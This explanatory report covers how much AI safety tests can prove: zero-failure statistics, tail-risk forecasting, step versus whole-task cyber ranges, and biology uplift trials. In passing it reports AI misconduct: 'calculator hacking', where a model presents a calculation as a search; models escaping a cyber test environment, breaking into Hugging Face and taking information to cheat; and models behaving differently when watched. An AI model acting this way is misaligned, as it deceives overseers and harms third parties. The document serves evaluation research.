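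Anthropic likewise judged in 2026 that its Mythos 5 model fell below the threshold for new kinds of weapon, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, describes current tests in general as not yet sufficient to rule out a harmful capability.

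Buck Shlegeris, who leads the research group Redwood Research, predicted in the Transformer article that inability arguments would fail within a year. He was about right for known biological weapons, since Anthropic and OpenAI both lost confidence during 2025 that they could rule out their models helping novices make them. The argument lasted until the summer of 2026 for the highest level of cyber capability.

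A developer whose model passes the tests has to use another kind of argument, usually control. OpenAI did this when it cited Astra's safeguards to justify releasing it. But Clymer and colleagues give the control argument the same structure as the inability argument. It claims that the model and its users cannot get around the safeguards, rather than that the model cannot do the harm. The evidence is the red team's failed attempts to break the safeguards instead of the model's failed proxy tasks, and someone still has to argue that real attackers would fail too. Control also requires the developer to keep the model's weights secure, so a company that publishes its weights, such as Moonshot, has much less to rely on once its models pass.

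## How much can a test with no failures prove?

For an inability argument or a control argument, the best possible test result is no safety failures. How much this result proves depends mainly on how rare the harm is.

### The rule of three

AdvBench, a widely used safety benchmark, consists of 520 harmful requests. Suppose a model refuses all of them. Let *p* be the probability that it gives a harmful answer to a request of this kind. If the answers are independent of each other, the probability of *n* refusals in a row is

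(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A tester can ask how large *p* could be before a clean result would have been a remarkable piece of luck. Statisticians usually draw the line at a 5% chance. When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e^(−*np*), and e^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05. So the largest rate that the result leaves open is

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a test of 520 requests produces no harmful answers, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.6% on the rate of harmful answers, or about one in 174 requests.

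The bound is useful for ruling out common failures. A model that complied with one harmful request in 50 would have less than one chance in 30,000 of passing AdvBench without a failure. But a model that complied with one in 100,000 would pass 99.5% of the time, and over a billion such requests it would produce about 10,000 harmful answers. A test with no failures hardly distinguishes this model from one that would produce no harmful answers. To lower the bound to 1 in 100,000, the tester would need about 300,000 requests without a failure.

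### How far a clean result should shift the odds

An official who already has an opinion about the model needs to know how much to change it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out with a likelihood ratio, the same comparison that decided the earlier example of the 100 protocols. It divides the probability of a clean result at a worrying harm rate, *p*₁, by its probability at an acceptable rate, *p*₀:

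Λ = [(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)]ⁿ

To update the odds that the model has the worrying rate, the official multiplies them by the ratio Λ. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence of safety.

Kaur sets the acceptable rate at half the worrying one, since a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most commonly claim. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the worse model has a 59% chance of no failures in 520 requests and the better one has a 77% chance, a ratio of 0.77 between the two. Someone who started with a 50% probability that the model was the worse one would lower it only to about 44% after a clean result. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, 458 clean requests shift the odds tenfold toward the better model.

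Here is what happens to the odds that a model has the higher of two rates after a test of 520 requests:

| Rates compared | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | divided by 13.7 | divided by 6.8 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | divided by 1.30 | multiplied by 1.54 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | divided by 1.03 | multiplied by 1.95 |
| 0.001% and 0.0005% | divided by 1.003 | multiplied by 1.99 |

As the harm gets rarer, a test with no failures provides less and less evidence, approaching none, while a single failure comes close to doubling the odds that the higher rate is correct. The two results are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about 0.133%. Below that rate, one failure is stronger evidence than a test with no failures. This threshold is inversely proportional to the size of the test, so for 100,000 requests it is about 0.0007%.

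Kaur correctly emphasises that above the crossing point a test with no failures is the stronger evidence, and gives the 1% rate as an example. This is easy to misread, because at that rate a single failure also favours the better model. In 520 requests, the worse model should fail about five times and the better one two or three times, so one failure fits the better model more closely. A single failure counts against the tested model only if the worse model's failure rate is below about 0.27%.

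One failure can at most double the odds here because both hypotheses allow for some failures. But if a developer claims that a model can't do something at all, one genuine success refutes the claim, however many times the model failed before.

Kaur also considers a very large benchmark of 100,000 requests. A clean result can't even halve the odds that a model has the worrying failure rate if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur calls this an impossibility, but the evidence weakens gradually as the rate falls, and the cut-off depends on the reduction in odds required and the alternative considered. It would be about 4.6 in 100,000 for a tenfold reduction, or 0.7 in 100,000 for halving the odds if the alternative were a model that never fails. None of these choices would make a benchmark of ordinary size informative about a one-in-a-million harm.

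Halving the odds is also a low standard when the harm is catastrophic. If releasing a dangerous model does 100 times as much harm as needlessly withholding a safe one, as in the earlier invented example, someone who starts from even odds needs them to shift a hundredfold to justify release. That takes 915 requests without a failure when the worrying rate is 1%, about 9,200 when it is 0.1%, and about 92,000 when it is 0.01%. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items.

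Kaur works at APIsec, a security company that may have an interest in showing that skilled attacks are more valuable than fixed benchmarks. But Kaur's stated purpose is to defend benchmarks against critics who consider them nearly worthless. The mathematics is also decades old, and anyone can reproduce these figures with a calculator.

### Better tests instead of longer ones

A test with no failures can give good evidence that a model does not cause a harm often. A model with a 1% harm rate has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 requests without a failure, and seven of the eight test sets have at least that many. Comparing two models takes more requests. A tester needs about 3,700 per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that one fails 1% of the time and the other 0.5%.

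For rare harms, Kaur advises finding a test that separates safe models from unsafe ones more sharply. If a red team can break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones, a full campaign that fails against a model lowers the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold. A fixed benchmark would need roughly 4,400 requests without a failure to lower the odds as much in the comparison of 0.1% and 0.05% failure rates. Three failed campaigns would lower the odds more than 700-fold.

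These success rates are invented. The 10% rate against acceptable models matters as much as the 90% rate against unacceptable ones. If a team could also break 85% of acceptable models, five failed campaigns by that team would shift the odds less than one by the first team. Companies that report only an "attack success rate" leave out the rate for acceptable models.

Evaluators can also miscount the trials. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each one based on the previous answer, has run only one trial. A second trial would require starting again with a different expert, or with the same expert if they had no memory of the first attempt.

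The 90% figure also needs evidence. Kaur recommends a positive control, which means running the same procedure on a model known to have the capability and reporting how often the procedure finds it. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish that rate. Even a good control could mislead if the new model, unlike the control, behaves differently when a task looks like a test.

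### What the arithmetic assumes

All these figures treat the requests as independent, but benchmark makers often write many variations on one template. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the next. Survey researchers have a standard correction for this:

effective *n* = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

where *m* is the average number of items in a family and *ρ* is the correlation between answers within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, AdvBench's 520 requests would count as about 153, and the upper bound would rise from 0.6% to about 2%. The correction is approximate, but clustering always makes a clean result weaker.

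What counts as a trial also matters. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but its report doesn't give the number that were bad. Users would want to know the rate per response, since responses are what they receive.

The other assumption is that the test requests are representative of real use. If they aren't, adding more of the same kinds only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong rate. Suppose 1% of real requests are of a kind that the benchmark leaves out, and the model gives harmful answers to a tenth of those. Its overall harm rate is then at least 0.1%. If it gave no harmful answers to a million requests of the kinds the benchmark includes, the calculated upper bound would be 3 in a million, less than 1/300 of the actual rate.

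Kaur compared prompts from two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. By two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This is a problem for estimating harm in ordinary use, but less clearly one for estimating what attackers could do, since the benchmarks imitate attacks and might closely resemble real ones. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle the question.

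### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers ran into the same limits long before language models existed. For civil airliners, the most often quoted requirement is less than one catastrophic failure per billion operating hours. Even at a rate of one per billion, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much confidence a period of perfect operation can justify. They imagine an observer who starts with no opinion, giving every possible failure rate equal weight, and then sees the software run for *t*₀ hours without failing. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing:

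*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

If *t* equals *t*₀, this is one half. A perfect record therefore gives only even odds of another perfect period of the same length. To have even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the observer would first have to watch a billion failure-free hours, which is about 114,000 years. The same reasoning gives a model with 520 clean answers about even odds of getting through the next 520, and roughly one chance in 2,000 of getting through the next million. (It is also why developers of driverless cars need so many test miles.)

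Littlewood and Strigini concede that complete ignorance is an unrealistic starting point, so they also work out what an observer would have to believe before a test to reach a given conclusion after it. In one of their examples, the observer concludes after 1,000 failure-free hours that the software has a 50% chance of lasting another million. To reach that conclusion, the observer must have put the chance at 46% before the test began, so the test raised it by only about four percentage points.

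A strong prior belief might come from a good track record. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, an observer who started out ignorant should estimate the chance of success next time as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five successes that is six in seven, or about 86%, which is far too low for an airliner. The calculation also assumes that the new product is like the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity for software. A developer who cites the good behaviour of its earlier models faces both problems.

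Highly reliable software may exist, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that nobody can know in advance that a complex system is so reliable. They mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in 1990. Engineers can build a bridge to bear more weight than it will ever carry, but software usually has no comparable stress to build a margin against. It fails on particular combinations of inputs, some extremely rare. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each showed up only once in 5,000 years of running.

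Later safety engineers largely accepted this point. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the 2010 edition of the international safety standard IEC 61508 recognises that showing ultra-high reliability by statistical testing is very difficult. One way to avoid this problem is to design systems that don't depend on ultra-reliable software. British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s did not let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that required greater reliability had to have separate protection.

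### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

A count of refusals doesn't show how close the model came to giving a harmful answer. Two refusals count the same even if the chance of a harmful answer was one in 50 for the first request and one in a billion for the second.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, looked for such near misses by repeating each question. They gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around refusals. Llama-3.1-8B's single default answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. That 74% may be too high, because another AI model judged the answers, and even a judge that rarely makes mistakes could wrongly label one answer in 10,000 as harmful.

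Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation. To reduce the number of samples needed, Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. With this method, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. However, an innocent rewording of the request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may not apply to another.

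Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use near misses to predict the worst case among requests that nobody has tested. For each test request they estimate *p*, the probability of the harmful behaviour, and convert it to a score:

*ψ* = −log(−log *p*)

A higher score means a more dangerous request. Let *S*(*ψ*) be the share of requests that score above *ψ*. Among the most dangerous requests, the logarithm of this share often falls roughly in a straight line:

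log *S*(*ψ*) ≈ *aψ* + *b*

The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. The worst of *n* requests should score about *ψ* = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*, the point where *S* is 1/*n*.

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time. A factor of ten is a large error, but a test of 900 requests with no failures would have given no forecast of the worst case. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the forecast erred in the dangerous direction, too low, about a third of the time. They never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and they assumed that the test requests and the later ones came from the same source.

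Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic. For all eleven models, it underestimated the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. One possible reason is that the line curves beyond the tested range. Another is that the test set lacks a rare and especially dangerous kind of prompt, so the line describes only the common kinds. A better forecasting formula can't correct for such an unrepresentative sample if the common prompts carry no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum instead retrain the model so that its worst cases fall closer to the line. This worked in their experiments, on models much smaller than the leading ones.

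A different approach is to search for rare failures in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues find the prompts that produce the worst behaviour, generate variations on them, and repeat. If each of three stages keeps the worst tenth, the remaining prompts represent a one-in-a-thousand event. As few as 200 evaluations were enough to estimate how often models produced extremely long answers. But the probabilities apply to prompts that the method generates, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as frequencies in real use.

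OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to bring tests closer to real use by replaying past conversations. The company takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the last answer from each, and has the new model write a replacement. It counts the bad answers to forecast how often they will occur after release, then checks the forecast against real traffic. In a study of about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of bad behaviour, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, although some errors were around ten times larger.

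The biggest miss for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and found 35.2. The researchers attribute most of that error to differences between the simulation and the real product, which they expect they can fix. The full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, also reports that simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Simulation was more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half.

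The replayed conversations represent ordinary use well, at least until people start using the new model differently. But the sample is finite, and OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million, so OpenAI still relies on red teams and targeted tests for the rarest harms.

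## What do tests of separate skills show about a complete dangerous task?

If a model fails every attempt at a dangerous task, evaluators learn little about how close it is to succeeding. They therefore often split the end-to-end task, the complete sequence of steps that leads to the harm, into component skills and test each separately. A model might improve a great deal at one stage of a cyberattack while still failing every attack, and only a test of that stage would show the improvement.

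Splitting a dangerous task into steps also helps when nobody can responsibly run the whole task, as with a biological weapon, or when the whole task takes too long. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429 for each successful attack on one simulated company network. But release decisions depend on whether a model can complete the whole task, and inferring that from its results on the steps requires assumptions about how the steps combine.

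### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a task has ten steps and a model succeeds at each 90% of the time. If the steps are independent, the model has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of completing all ten in one pass. At 50% per step, the chance is about one in a thousand.

A model that can notice a mistake and try again is much more likely to complete the whole task. If it succeeds half the time on each try and gets three tries per step, it gets through a step with probability 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%, and through ten steps with probability 0.875¹⁰, or about 26%. If every mistake is final, the same model gets through ten steps with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

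The assumption of independence matters even more. Imagine 100 attempts in which each step would go wrong in 10. If the same 10 attempts go wrong at every step, the other 90 succeed. If each step goes wrong in a different 10, none succeed. Ten steps at 90% are therefore compatible with any success rate from 0 to 90% for the whole task. What always holds is

P(whole) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × … × P(S₁₀ | S₁, …, S₉)

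where Sᵢ means that the model succeeds at step i. Every factor after the first is the chance of success at a step given that the model did the earlier steps itself. A component test usually starts the model from a position that the evaluators prepared, so it measures something slightly different. The model's own earlier work might leave it in a worse position than theirs, or in a better one, since it knows what it has already tried.

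### What forty failures can show

In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether early Gemini models could set themselves up and acquire resources without human help. They divided each task into milestones, prepared a starting position for each milestone, and ran the model from there ten times, as *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes. On one task with four milestones, two Gemini 1.0 models each failed all forty runs. From this, Phuong and colleagues put the chance of completing the task in a single trial below 1 in 2,700. Forty failed attempts at the whole task would have supported an upper limit of only about 1 in 11.

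The improvement comes from multiplying four small probabilities, so it depends on the milestones being independent. If one hidden factor determines whether all four succeed in a given attempt, the forty failures provide no more evidence than forty failures at the whole task, and the bound returns to 1 in 11.

A bound on the chance of success in one trial also doesn't apply to a model that keeps trying. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use the same record to calculate how many tries at a milestone a model can make while its chance of finishing the task stays at or below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. The answer is at least 169 tries if every failure sends the model back to the beginning, but only 10 if the model keeps the milestones it has passed.

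With *k* milestones, a small success probability *p* at each, and *B* tries in total, the chance of finishing is roughly

*Bp*ᵏ if every failure means starting over, and

(*Bp*)ᵏ / *k*! if the model keeps its progress,

as long as the result is small. With four milestones, doubling the number of tries doubles the first figure and multiplies the second by 16. A model with an 8.8% chance at each milestone could have produced the forty failures, though only with a probability of 2.5%. If that model kept its progress, it would almost certainly finish within 169 tries. Real tasks usually allow some progress to survive a mistake, since a program that works stays on the disk.

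All these figures rest on the assumptions that the model has no other route to the goal and does no better in real use than it did from the prepared positions. The forty failures can't establish either assumption. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Højmark and others that milestone estimates can understate how often agents complete the whole task. A safety argument based on such estimates could therefore make a model look safer than it is.

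### Passing every part

A long task also requires planning, carrying results forward and recovering from errors, which tests of separate steps mostly leave out. Mathematics is convenient for studying this difference because the problems are harmless and a program can check the answers. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave six models 354 problems that another model had divided into intermediate steps. Each model tried every step separately, then tried the full problem with no help, with an outline of the steps, and with both the outline and the correct answers to the steps. On 33% to 48% of the problems, depending on the model, it solved every tested step at least once in eight tries but never solved the full problem, even when given the answers to the steps. Removing likely grading errors lowered the range to 24% to 37%.

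Wang and colleagues chose problems on which a small model had already shown this kind of gap, so these shares are not typical of mathematics problems in general. "Every step" also leaves out the last one, combining the results, because the researchers couldn't test it separately without giving away the answer. Some of these failures may therefore have happened at that untested step. An evaluator who lists the steps of a dangerous task could easily leave out the same step.

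A pilot with ten programming problems gave a different result. Models succeeded in 6.5% of attempts with no help, 41.2% with an outline, and 88.8% with an outline and working versions of the parts. Combining the parts was apparently not the main difficulty in these problems.

A model may also perform a step less well as part of a larger task. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) asked models to estimate the heights of blocks from noisy measurements, and to build towers, which required the same estimates. They used each model's scores on the separate skills to simulate how well it would build if it used those skills fully. Most models did worse than predicted, often because they took too few measurements when building. The two best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, came close to the prediction. The tasks were simple,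 and the models date from early 2025. If newer models have closed the gap, an evaluator who still discounts component scores by the old shortfall will underestimate what those models can do.

In cybersecurity, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, collected 40 capture-the-flag challenges from professional-level competitions and wrote a series of questions for each, leading up to the hidden string. The questions gave partial credit to models that could rarely solve a whole challenge, and also served as guidance. Here are the results for four of the eight models, with one attempt each:

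| Model | Average share of questions answered | Challenges solved without the questions | Challenges solved with the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 46.8% | 4 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.9% | 7 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| GPT-4o | 28.7% | 5 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 20.5% | 3 of 40 | 6 of 40 |

The model that answered the most questions solved fewer whole challenges than two of the others, and guidance helped only some of the models. The first column alone would therefore have been a poor guide to the other two. The models are long out of date, however, and a difference of one or two challenges could be luck.

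### Failing one part

Failure can support a firmer conclusion than success. If every route to the harm goes through a certain step, then

P(whole) ≤ P(step)

whether or not the steps are independent. A model that manages a necessary step 2% of the time can't complete the whole task on its own in more than 2% of single attempts. Unlike the multiplication above, this needs only one good test. The difficulty is showing that the step is necessary, and that no person, tool or other model can do it instead.

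An example from Zhang and colleagues shows that a small piece of information can make up for a missing step. GPT-4o failed the second of five questions, which asked what file contained a certain flaw. The third question happened to name the file, and GPT-4o answered the last three questions correctly, solving the challenge.

Human attackers can do many of the steps in an attack themselves. Suppose a group can do nine of the ten steps in an attack but can't do the tenth. Model A does the tenth step 60% of the time and fails at everything else, so its average across the steps is 6%. Model B does the first nine perfectly and can't do the tenth, so its average is 90%. Despite its lower average, Model A is more dangerous in this group's hands, because it raises the group's chance of success from zero to 60%, while Model B may save the group time but leaves its chance at zero.

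An early failure can also prevent evaluators from learning about later steps. In April 2026, UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. The model did not complete the attack because it got stuck among the ordinary office computers on the network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* therefore cautions against concluding that the model is bad at attacking industrial systems. Its skill with the industrial equipment went largely untested, so the result does not rule out that it could help an attacker who already had access to that equipment.

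### How whole attacks changed within a year

Cooling Tower is one of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model can carry out a complete attack without harming anyone. Another, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network and has 32 steps. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. The best single run completed 22 steps, or 69% of the total. Those steps account for only about 6 of the 14 hours that AISI then estimated a human expert would need, because some steps take much longer than others.

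With ten times the budget, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and did not complete the attack in any of its 10 runs. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs, the first model to do so. Its seven failed runs must have averaged about 18 steps, so the overall average of 22 is a poor description of both the successful and the failed runs.

GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview differed less on single-skill tests than on the complete attack. On AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to The Decoder, but GPT-5.4 had never finished The Last Ones. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.5, did better than Mythos Preview on a range of single-skill tasks but finished the attack in 2 of 10 runs, one fewer than Mythos Preview. A difference of one run in ten could easily be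 due to chance.

AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview, still under the same name, had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The model's April failure at Cooling Tower was out of date after about a month.

Tests of single skills can also make an open-weight model look closer to the frontier than it is at whole attacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, found that DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5 on single-skill tasks. On The Last Ones, a range that tests a whole attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model than Opus 4.5. A regulator who looked only at the single-skill results would have missed this gap, though AISI treats the comparison on ranges as weaker evidence because it has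 only a few of them.

These ranges had no active defenders, and their designers had planted a route through each network. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on a harder range with stronger security and no planted route. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved it in none. Sol had scored 96.7% on OpenAI's set of capture-the-flag challenges in July, so a model can score almost perfectly on separate challenges and still fail every completed run of a full attack.

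The Astra results show that the models can link many steps together and find a route that nobody laid out for them, but not how often they would succeed against a large company whose security staff are watching. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no people were defending the network, and some of the usual Windows protections were off. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, as Zorz recounts.

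### Early warnings

One reason to keep testing separate skills is to get a warning before a model can do the whole task. AISI tracks the length of single-skill tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take, and uses the trend to help governments prepare. It says these tasks cover only some of the abilities needed for a real attack. If a component test is meant as an early warning, it should err towards alarm, because a false alarm leads to a closer look or some unnecessary precautions, while a warning that arrives after the model can do the whole task is useless.

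Small improvements on each step of a long task can greatly increase how often a model completes the whole task. If the 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and independent, a model that succeeded at each step 90% of the time would complete about 3% of its attacks. It would complete 30% at 96.3% per step, and 60% at 98.4%. An evaluator who waits for full successes may therefore see none until the model's success rate on each step is already high.

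In cybersecurity, tests of separate skills gave early warning of a complete attack. No model completed any of AISI's expert-level single-skill tasks before April 2025, and the first complete attack on The Last Ones came a year later. By May 2026 the single-skill tests had stopped being informative because the best models succeeded nearly 100% of the time on even the longest tasks. AISI had to limit the models' token budget to measure a trend.

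### The bottleneck may be elsewhere

Critics of this approach object that an alarming score may measure a step that was never an obstacle. CSIS argues that a skill becomes dangerous only when it weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm, which depends on what the actor already has. A model that explains uranium enrichment adds little for someone with no centrifuges, and a model that writes propaganda doesn't provide an audience. In biology, CSIS contrasts a large gain in novices' ability to write a laboratory protocol with a 153-person laboratory trial that found no significant effect on completing the work.

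A bottleneck is the step that limits how often or how fast someone can complete the whole task. Suppose an attack takes 100 days, including 5 to write a convincing email and 60 to find a way in. A model that writes the email instantly saves 5 days, while one that halves the time needed to find a way in saves 30, though the second model's test result would look less impressive.

The same objection can also mean that tests understate a model's danger. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) criticize cyber tests for concentrating on exploiting flaws and often neglecting reconnaissance, avoiding detection and keeping access to a network. An older Gemini model they tested solved 6.25% of the challenges on exploiting flaws but 40% of those on operational security, which includes avoiding detection. If attackers lack skill in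 operational security, tests that concentrate on exploiting flaws would have made this model look safer than it was.

Both positions seem right about different domains. Every step of a cyberattack can take place on a computer, so few physical obstacles stood between progress on separate skills and a complete attack. CSIS describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cyber test carried out a complete chain of steps against a real company. They escaped from their test environment, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and took information that helped them cheat. Making a biological weapon requires materials and laboratory work that a model can't supply, so the same rise in component scores is weaker evidence about the complete task. But once a model removes one bottleneck, the next hardest step becomes the bottleneck, so a skill that didn't matter last year might matter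 now. An evaluator who can't identify the current bottleneck has a weak argument for ignoring a high score.

### Finding the bottleneck

Rodriguez and colleagues used detailed timelines of real incidents from Mandiant, Google's security subsidiary, and asked experts to estimate the relative time and expense of each stage in past attacks. The results show where human attackers spend their time and money, but they are less reliable for predicting where a model working alone will get stuck, because some tasks that are easy for people are hard for models.

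Evaluators can supply one step at a time and see whether the model then finishes the task. Wang and colleagues' experiment and the guided questions in Cybench both use versions of this method. It could also help answer a question that AISI left open about the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI points out that evaluators can't tell from the run records whether the next step was too hard or the model was losing track of a long plan. Starting the model just past the point where it stalled would help distinguish the two. If it then completed the later steps, the missing step was probably the bottleneck. If it stalled again after another ten or so, difficulty with long-range planning would be the more likely explanation.

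When the concern is a person using the model, CSIS in effect recommends separate uplift studies for novices, experts, organisations and states. Researchers could go further by withholding the model's help on a single step. If people do just as well without it, the model's score on that step is a poor measure of the danger they pose. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues instead measured how much help a model needed from an expert.

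Zero Energy is harder to analyse in this way because its network has no planted route. There is no list of steps until a model finds a route, and the next model may find a different one. Evaluators can vary the defences instead. AISI could turn the missing Windows protections back on, correct the configuration mistake and add a security team, one change at a time. If the Astra models kept succeeding until the security team was added, avoiding detection would be the skill to test next.

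## What did biology trials find when steps and whole workflows were both measured?

Biology has no equivalent of a cyber range, so researchers have tested novices, with and without language models, on harmless tasks that resemble parts of the dangerous work. Two such studies appeared in February 2026. In one, novices with language models were about four times as accurate on computer tasks as novices without them. In the other, language models made no significant difference to how many novices completed a set of three core laboratory tasks.

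### Computer tasks

Benchmark scores had already caused concern. METR recounts that in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions from the Virology Capabilities Test in the experts' own specialties. Reflection AI's Beam later scored 52% on the same test. Experts wrote the test's questions in technical language, whereas a novice using the same model has to work out what to ask and notice when an answer is wrong.

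*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured how much language models helped novices on eight sets of biology problems, including the virology test. Ten people from fields such as philosophy and political science answered multiple-choice and written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with language models and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer design and coding problems. Most did a single problem, either with models or without. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Those with models could consult several, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

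Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts attempted four of the task sets without models, and the novices with models outperformed them on three.

The assisted novices did significantly better on nearly all the task sets. For a long virology design problem, the researchers gave every novice the published paper that described the method, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups. The models working alone often did better than the novices who used them, so the novices did not get as much help from them as they could have. Only ten people answered the multiple-choice and written questions, so a few unusual participants could have affected those results.

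A large ratio can also go with poor performance. *Novice Uplift?* (2026), a critical commentary, puts novices' accuracy at about 5% without models and 17% with them. If those figures are roughly right, novices with models still got about five in six answers wrong. The figures give a ratio of 3.4, so Zhang, Knight and colleagues must have calculated theirs differently.

### The laboratory trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the other study in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models and was then randomly assigned to one of two groups. The 76 people in the first group could use only the internet, while the 77 in the second could also use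 the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers.

The trial consisted of 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no written procedures and no technical help from staff. They had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

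The five tasks were micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production form the "core" sequence, which models the essential path to producing a virus. The main outcome, which the researchers registered before the trial, was whether a participant succeeded at all three.

| Task | Succeeded with internet only | Succeeded with language models |
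|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 59 of 76 (77.6%) | 63 of 77 (81.8%) |
| Cell culture | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 53 of 77 (68.8%) |
| Molecular cloning | 14 of 76 (18.4%) | 12 of 77 (15.6%) |
| Virus production | 9 of 76 (11.8%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |
| RNA quantification | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 8 of 77 (10.4%) |
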